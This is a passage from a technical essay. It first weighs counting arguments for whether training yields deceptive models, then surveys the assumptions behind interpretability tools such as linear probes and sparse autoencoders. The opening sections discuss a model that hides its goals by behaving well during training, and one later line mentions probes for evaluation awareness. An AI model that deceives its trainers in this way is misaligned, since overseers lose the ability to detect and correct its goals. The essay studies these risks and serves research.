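The most direct reply to the parody is that it should count weight settings instead of functions. Training searches over weights, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones do. Functions that generalise are therefore less rare when counted this way. The sampling experiments described earlier support this, since the typical random network that fitted its training images did far better than guessing on new ones. Counting weight settings therefore doesn't predict that networks overfit badly, so the parody doesn't work against a counting argument based on them.

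The corrected counting argument concerns the share of high-scoring weight settings that belong to deceptive models. Another commenter on the post explains why that share might be large. Specifying that a model has some goal takes fewer bits than specifying that its goal is to be helpful, and the leftover bits can take any value. For instance, if the intended goal fixes 60 bits of the weights and a deceptive model's goal fixes only 20, there are $2^{40}$ times as many settings for the deceptive model, other things being equal.

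A deceptive model may also need extra machinery to connect its goal to good behaviour, and if that took 80 more bits, the ratio would reverse. The commenter replies that the debate concerns very capable models, which by assumption can already plan far ahead and reason about their own training. This reply works only if the model already has these abilities and uses them as the argument requires. Counting by weights therefore makes the argument coherent, but it again relies on the simplicity argument's premise that all the models share the same machinery.

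Nobody has measured these shares. Guess and check is feasible only for small networks, none of which could plan. Scherlis and Belrose's method estimates the volume around one trained network at a time, so a comparison would need known examples of both kinds of model. Even then, the volumes around a few examples wouldn't give the total volume for each kind.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against deceptive models. One is spectral bias, the preference for low frequencies, since a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They also describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Neither bias justifies a number that low. Spectral bias need not prevent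 sharp changes in behaviour once a network has learned a feature for such a cue. And a language model that writes out its reasoning can carry out many steps even if each pass through the network is shallow.

Langosco and co-workers trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. When they moved the coin, the network ran to the right instead of collecting it. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Countless other rules would have fitted those episodes, so counting rules would not have predicted the result. But the network had no representation of being in training, and training could correct its mistaken rule because the rule lowered its score once the coin moved. A deceptive model's goal would never lower its score in training. The experiment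 therefore supports the objection's general point that networks generalise well, but it does not test the second premise of the counting argument.

### Which prior describes a model trained in stages

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continues the dispute by restating the problem of indifference with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous until someone specifies the process that produces it.

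A critic in the comments replied that this doesn't matter much, because friendly goals would take up a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of sampling. The post's author answered that this reply was itself a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness. The critic then proposed a definite process: take an enormous transformer, consider every possible setting of its weights, keep the ones that are superintelligent, and ask what fraction is friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point and drew a comparison with biology. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times because they are useful.

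The example of legs shows that rarity in the space of possibilities is weak evidence when selection favours the rare thing. But it is an imperfect comparison for deceptive models, because legs help an animal to survive and so selection can act on them directly, while a deceptive model's behaviour in training gives selection nothing to act on. The author's more modest conclusion still holds that counting arguments provide some evidence, and less of it the further the imagined sampling process is from how developers actually train models.

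By that standard, sampling all possible weights is a poor description of current practice. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. The natural prior for the later stages is the model that the first stage produced, just as in the generalisation bound that encodes only the change in the weights. That model already has concepts such as honesty, so specifying them may take little extra description, which weakens the fourth premise of the simplicity argument. It has also learned from descriptions of deceit and of machine-learning methods, so the reasoning that a deceptive model needs may take little extra computation, which weakens the speed argument. The critic in the 2026 exchange also distinguished random networks from trained ones. He put the chance that a random superintelligent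 network is friendly at practically zero, but his estimates for models trained first on text and then further spanned an enormous range, with averages of very roughly 20% and 50%. He said that he had made the numbers up for illustration. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from assumptions about training rather than from the count.

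## What a probe assumes

Claims that a trained model already has a concept such as honesty usually rest on probes. A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activation vector $h$ at some layer, and label each input with the property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun. They leave the network's weights alone and train only the probe. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities:

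$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Researchers then treat the probe's accuracy on new inputs as a measure of how well the activations encode the property.

What we can infer from a probe's accuracy depends on the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. A very restricted probe can instead miss information that the network stores in a form the probe can't detect.

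Choosing a probe family sets a prior over how the network stores information. A linear probe gives zero probability to any encoding that a weighted sum can't recover, and a squared penalty on its weights adds a Gaussian prior over the remaining encodings. Choosing the labels sets a prior over which concepts the network has, since a probe can only find concepts that researchers have labeled.

### The linear representation hypothesis

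Researchers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In its simplest form, an activation is a sum

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often run together: that the network stores features in this way, and that a weighted sum can read them back. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and an inner product of 0.1, then reading along $v_1$ gives $f_1 + 0.1f_2$ instead of $f_1$. With many overlapping features, such errors can add up until a linear probe fails, even though the storage is linear.

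There are several reasons to expect linear storage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle directions easily. Layer normalisation rescales activations, so information in a vector's direction survives it better than information in its length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that representations of concepts become linear in a simplified model of next-word prediction. Experiments have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and adding one to a model's activations changes its behaviour accordingly.

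The theory and the experiments don't match well, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

There are also known exceptions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found that the smallest recurrent networks it tested store a sequence in onion-like layers, so any single direction cuts through several of them. Larger networks of the same type used linear subspaces. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another.

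A linear probe can succeed on some of these exceptions. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, a probe can give each day a weight vector that points at its position. The correct day then scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. The probe is always right, although no single direction represents the day. High linear accuracy therefore shows that flat boundaries separate the labels, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

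The exceptions refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, with a maximum error fixed in advance. They cite 2025 work by Jack Merullo and co-workers that shows why this is necessary. In the same models, the relation between countries and capitals was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives wasn't. The difference correlated with how often the pairs occurred together in the training data.

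### The Othello case

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture each other's discs by surrounding them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without a quarter of all possible games still had an error rate of only 0.02% on a test set that included those games, so memorised games can't explain the result.

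Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while probes with a hidden layer were nearly perfect. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation doesn't have a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the best accuracy at any layer, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

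| Source | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $p$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then $m = cp$, so $c = mp$. If the network stores $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, a probe with a hidden layer can multiply them to recover the colour, but a linear probe can't, because it only computes a weighted sum.

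The linear probes' scores on colour fit this account. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that classified every empty tile correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 76.5%.

The network and the linear form of the probe stayed the same, so only the assumption about the concept changed. Li and colleagues were right that this network doesn't store colours linearly, but concluding that it stores the *board* nonlinearly also requires assuming that it represents the board in terms of black and white. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used the same relabelling and got accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5%, depending on the layer.

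Relabelling can also make the linear hypothesis too easy to defend, because a researcher who may redefine the concept after every failure can nearly always find some linear version. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The network represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. In the Othello case, independent reasons support the new labels. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour, and some of the network's attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

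### Making the assumption explicit

Researchers long argued informally about whether probes should be simple. Between 2019 and 2021, three proposals replaced this argument with measurements.

Hewitt and Liang propose testing the probe on meaningless labels. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the assignments. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's score on real parts of speech is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, because that probe can learn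 random labels almost as well.

Control tasks with random labels also rest on assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal model for that task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective on a control task and the most selective on other tests. The paper questions the assumption that any success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

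Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for the probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version of the code adds bits for the probe's weights, measured by their divergence from a prior, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The other, prequential coding, retrains the probe as more labels are sent, so the code is shorter if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. Both codes are long if the probe has to memorise the labels.

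One of their results comes from ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context. That vector identifies the word, which is enough to determine its random tag but not always its part of speech, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs tested, and description length did so for none.

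Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat the probe family as a prior in the strict sense. Their probe specification $P$ is a prior over the probe's outputs $f$, given for example by an architecture and a Gaussian distribution over its weights. They score it by the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over that prior:

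$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid f)\,p(f \mid h, P)\,df.$$

Suppose there are ten words, each a noun or a verb, which makes 1,024 possible labellings. A narrow specification spreads its prior evenly over 8 of these and a broad one over all 1,024. If the true labelling is among the 8, the narrow specification has a marginal likelihood of 1/8 and the broad one 1/1,024. Otherwise the narrow one has a marginal likelihood of zero. The negative base-2 logarithms of 1/8 and 1/1,024 are 3 and 10, which are the numbers of bits needed to describe the labelling under each specification.

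For each representation, Immer and colleagues chose the specification with the highest marginal likelihood. On tasks about single words and the grammatical links between them, this was seldom a linear probe, except for random representations. Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour linear probes, but their measure, selectivity, favours probes that cannot memorise. Marginal likelihood favours probes that explain the real labels with as little flexibility as possible, which can still mean a hidden layer because some real patterns need one.

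Each of these methods still depends on a prior. Voita and Titov had to choose a distribution over probe weights, and Immer and colleagues considered only linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. But these methods let other researchers see the assumption and vary it.

### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when inserted into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average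 of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers also commonly check whether a probe works on data unlike its training set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the probes reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 on a separate synthetic set. Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model treats a prompt as a test, did much worse. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another probe had a median of 0.485 but reached 0.931 on one benchmark, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have been misleading.

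The range of probes has widened too. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that learn which words to attend to, use only a few sparse autoencoder features, or measure similarity to each class's average example. Linear probes are still popular for their simplicity. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses them for "diagnostic clarity" rather than accuracy and tests them on languages absent from their training data.

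### Decoding and use

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and all later layers give $b$ a weight of zero. A probe can recover $b$ perfectly, although changing it would have no effect on the output. Better controls don't help here, because they only show that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

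The Othello network passes this test. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The more elaborate method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matches the altered board, averaged 0.12 errors.

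Even so, the board doesn't account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in a layer before the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for late positions, when few tiles are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and these simpler methods.

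The circle of weekdays shows a clearer gap between decoding and use. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that models use the circle for sums such as counting days forward from Monday, and that it reflects a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the second claim in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In sentences like "It was 9 a.m. on Tuesday", early hours shifted the activation towards Monday and late hours towards Wednesday. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation by a similar amount to the hours.

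Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation along the circle in sentences where the model had to predict an hour. The predicted hour barely changed. They also moved the activation by the same amount in a direction outside the plane of the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, and this shifted the prediction by one to two hours. So the model uses the time of day, but not the representation of it on the circle.

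Interventions also need a prior. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on two inputs and use a map to split its activations into parts that correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They swap one part between the runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every network matches every algorithm. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, on a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

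Restricting the map to linear functions blocks this result, but it also assumes the linear representation hypothesis again. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. The map's complexity may therefore provide information about a network that the score alone doesn't, much as description length does for probes.

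## What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations without the labels that a probe needs, then inspect what each entry in its learned dictionary responds to. What counts as a concept therefore depends on the training objective and the assumptions built into it.

The objective comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied it as a strategy that the visual cortex might use to represent natural images. Let $D$ be a dictionary whose columns are directions, and let each activation $x$ have a code $z$, a list of non-negative strengths, one per direction. Sparse coding minimises

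$$\sum_x \Big(\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z)\Big)$$

over the codes and the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the penalty $R(z)$ is usually the sum of the strengths. The columns of $D$ can't be longer than 1, since otherwise longer columns with smaller strengths would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. An overcomplete dictionary has more columns than the activations have dimensions.

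Like weight decay, the penalty corresponds to a prior, but over codes instead of weights, and proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(z)}$. The reconstruction error corresponds to the negative log-likelihood under Gaussian noise, so for a fixed dictionary, the code that minimizes the total loss is the MAP estimate.

With an overcomplete dictionary, several codes often fit an activation equally well, and the prior determines which one is selected. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One code uses the first two directions at strength 1 each, and another uses only the third at strength 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation, up to rounding. The strengths sum to 2 in the first code and 1.41 in the second, so the prior favours the second. This calculation doesn't show whether the network itself combined two concepts or used one.

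The likelihood assumes that an activation is a sum of concept directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, with each direction scaled by a single number for the concept's strength. The prior makes codes with few active concepts more probable. It also treats concepts as independent, because the penalty is a sum over concepts and the exponential of a sum is a product. Under this prior, the presence of "Paris" in an activation doesn't make "France" any more probable.

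Solving the minimisation separately for every activation is slow, so an SAE trains an encoder to predict the code in one step, usually with a single layer, $z = g(W^\top x + b)$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The predicted code may not be the best one for the dictionary. The main designs differ in $g$. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, a JumpReLU SAE sets values below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values.

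TopK has a prior even though it needs no penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) starts from a model in which each topic contributes to an activation a random number of times, possibly zero. Unlike the exponential prior, this model gives a strength of exactly zero a positive probability. Finding the true MAP estimate would require searching every combination of active topics, so SAEs with fixed sparsity let the encoder choose $k$ of them. This imposes a hard constraint, so with $k = 64$, a code with 65 active latents has zero prior probability, whatever the activation.

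### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the encoder adds further assumptions. A latent can single out a concept only if the region of activation space where the latent is active contains the concept's activations and no others. The shapes that the encoder allows for this region therefore limit which concepts the SAE can find.

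| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this requires of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A plane separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Where its score is among the $k$ highest | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts are far apart |

The angle condition for TopK is easiest to see without biases. Doubling an activation doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the choice of latents depends only on the activation's direction. The condition on dimension follows from using the same $k$ for every input, even though a concept that varies in thirty ways needs more latents than a concept that varies in one.

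Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could isolate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents had similar, somewhat low scores on both.

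The next test used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, it first passed 80% at $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU, which could use more latents for the larger clusters, explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings.

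Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE as an alternative meant to handle both problems. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points, multiplies these distances by a negative constant, and applies sparsemax to the resulting scores. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the rest add up to 1. If the constant is −1 and the squared distances are 0, 0.4 and 2, the latents have strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the squared distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all three latents are active, with strengths of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. The number of active latents can therefore vary between activations, and the region where a latent is active need not be everything on one side of a flat boundary.

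SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the near and the far cluster. Hindupur and colleagues then tried it on activations from real networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. TopK needed a different $k$ for each part of speech. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the best latents for every class and a perfect score on a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

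These experiments show that a mismatched encoder can miss a concept, but they favour SpaDE. Parts of speech and image classes are mutually exclusive, and their activations form clusters, which suits a method based on distance. SpaDE's concept strengths always add up to 1, so one concept can become stronger only if others become weaker. This is awkward when several concepts apply at once, as in a sarcastic French sentence about cooking. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mutually exclusive concepts, and they present SpaDE as an example of design from stated assumptions, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

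### Treating tokens as independent

The penalty is a sum over activations as well as over latents. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out what this means for text. The prior probability of the codes for a whole passage is

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t),$$

with the same distribution $P$ at every position $t$. The prior treats the concepts at each token as independent of those at every other token, and it expects the same number of active concepts at the start of a text as at the end. Shuffling all the tokens' activations would leave the SAE's objective unchanged.

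Activations in language models don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which roughly measures how many concepts are needed to describe them. This dimension rose steadily through the text, but stayed nearly flat for artificial data with constant statistics. They also measured how much of an activation's variance could be explained by a combination of earlier activations. With 500 tokens of context, they explained up to 80%, whereas 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would explain about 22%.

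Codes can be dependent even under an independence prior. If neighbouring activations are similar, a per-token encoder will usually give them similar codes, because the likelihood favours codes that fit. The prior has more influence when several codes fit about equally well, or when an activation contains more concepts than the SAE may use. For the second case, Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is at least the number of active latents, an SAE with low error must use different sets of latents for some points that are arbitrarily close together.

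Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each code into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}}).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encoder then encodes the rest, and only this new part has to be sparse. The prior therefore treats only the new information, rather than the whole code, as independent from token to token. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE, and both had normalised errors between 0.139 and 0.152.

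The predictable part captures structure that standard SAEs mostly miss:

- In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if both tokens came from the same event.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, they linked the words according to the correct reading. Standard SAE codes followed the misleading one.
- In chats, they separated the user's words from the assistant's and traced a smooth path through each conversation. On a measure of how much the path winds, they scored about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for standard SAEs.

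Some of this smoothness comes from the design. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same earlier tokens, so averages over those tokens tend to change slowly whatever the text is about. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 64% to 66% for the new part. The predictable part seems to carry mostly what stays roughly constant through a passage. Lubana and colleagues say that they still assume the new part is independent, and that training sometimes failed on Llama models until they changed the encoder. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant, and they suggest that standard SAEs may have the right prior there.

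Images raise the same problem in two dimensions. Vision models divide a picture into patches, and an object usually covers several neighbouring ones. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, split each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part for edges and small objects. Their prior adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2,$$

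where $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbouring patches, so a latent that is active on one patch of a lawn but not the next has a cost. A similar term with the opposite sign encourages contrast between neighbours in the local part.

They trained this Spatial-SAE on synthetic data with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four encoder types. It recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in every setting with TopK and BatchTopK (a TopK variant), in 98.7% of settings with JumpReLU and in 85.7% with ReLU. It always reconstructed the data less well than the standard SAE, except with JumpReLU. Part of the gain in recovery came from splitting the code in two, but adding the spatial penalty to an otherwise identical model improved the F1 score by up to another 6.9 points.

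On real photographs, the loss in reconstruction was greatest for fine detail. The standard SAE's advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 for slow changes across the image to 0.37 for rapid ones. Mencattini and colleagues accept this loss because they think concepts lie mostly in the slow changes. However, they judge concepts partly by comparing latents with hand-drawn regions, which are mostly smooth patches. A network may also use thin outlines or textures, which count for little in that comparison.

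### Splitting, absorption and circles

In feature splitting, several latents each represent part of what a researcher would call one concept. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Both make a latent's label misleading, since a latent labeled "lawn" may be inactive on half the lawns.

The sparsity prior can cause absorption even if the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction $a$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $b$, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then $a + b$. A dictionary with $a$ and $b$ reconstructs this activation using both latents, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ uses only the second latent, at strength 1.41. For other words that start with S, the sparsity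 penalty is the same under both dictionaries. The total penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

The argument works only because "short" always starts with S. If $b$ often occurred without $a$, the second dictionary would need a negative strength to represent it, which SAEs don't allow. Absorption therefore results from using a prior that treats concepts as independent when one concept implies another. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) credits Dorrell with a more general account from the same year, which derives both splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal dictionary must satisfy under an absolute-value penalty.

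One measurement by Mencattini and colleagues reflects both faults. For each labelled class of image region, they found the single latent that detected the class best and divided that latent's F1 score by a linear probe's. The average for a standard TopK SAE was 57.5%, so the activations contained directions that detected the classes much better than any single latent did. The Spatial-SAE raised the average to 65.4%, still far short of matching the probe.

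The amount of splitting also depends on the type of SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the latents that control which country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city. In three SAEs of the same size on the same layer, one selection method picked 12,900 ReLU latents, 2,828 TopK latents and 3,654 latents from a third design. Many of these hardly matter, but among those active in at least eight test contexts, the counts were still 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750. A researcher counting the components the model uses for this fact would therefore get answers that differ by a factor of more than six, depending on the SAE.

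Circles, like the one on which language models place the days of the week, are a problem for SAEs because no single direction can represent them. If an SAE uses one latent at a time to reconstruct a continuous circle, its average squared error is 6.4% of the activation's squared length with 7 evenly spaced directions, 1.7% with 14 and 0.4% with 28, so adding directions keeps reducing the error. Four directions could reconstruct the circle exactly if two could be active at once, but on a circle of radius 1 their strengths would add up to 1.27 on average instead of about 1, so the sparsity penalty still favours more directions with one active at a time.

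Extra latents for a circle are unavailable for other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, if each latent serves one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the total loss splits into

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is present, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest loss achievable on that feature with $n_i$ latents. Going from 14 to 28 latents on the circle removes about 0.09 percentage points of its error per latent, while a single latent would remove all of the error on an unrelated one-directional concept. If the two features are equally strong and we ignore the penalty, an extra latent reduces the expected loss more on the circle when the circle occurs more than about 1,100 times as often as the concept.

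Lubana and colleagues tested how a standard SAE represents a two-dimensional structure. They arranged nine words in a small graph, generated a 500-token random walk along its links, and gave the resulting list to Gemma-2-2B. The model began to predict neighbouring words, and its activations took on the graph's layout. This layout was clear in the predictable codes from Temporal Feature Analysis but only partly visible in the standard SAE codes. An average over recent words in a random walk would tend to reveal the layout anyway, so an intervention gives stronger evidence. When they replaced the last word's position in the layout with another word's, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words using the predictable codes, and for none using the standard SAE codes.

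### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap was as low as 30% for standard SAEs. To measure agreement, they pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible, and average the cosine similarities. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions, even in a different order.

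Song and colleagues argue that high agreement is achievable, based on a theorem about codes with at most $k$ active latents. If two dictionaries reconstruct a suitable dataset exactly with such codes, and neither dictionary can produce the same activation from two different codes, then the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scale of their columns. In a synthetic test with 16 true concepts, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and standard SAEs 0.63.

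The theorem gives little assurance about real SAEs. It uses a dataset of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of size $d$, which is 940,800 for the values of $d$ and $k$ in the synthetic test. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Smaller datasets may be enough, as the 50,000 examples in the synthetic test apparently were, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the data are combinations of at most $k$ concepts, so it applies only if the prior is right.

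Agreement between SAEs also fell in the synthetic tests when the dictionary was the wrong size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model. With 160 latents for 80 true concepts, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against one another, because several latents could represent the same concept equally well. With 80 latents for 800 concepts, they scored 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 against one another.

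On the small language model Pythia-160M, paired latents from TopK SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.80, in settings that Song and colleagues had chosen for high agreement. Similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how similar automatically written descriptions of the paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

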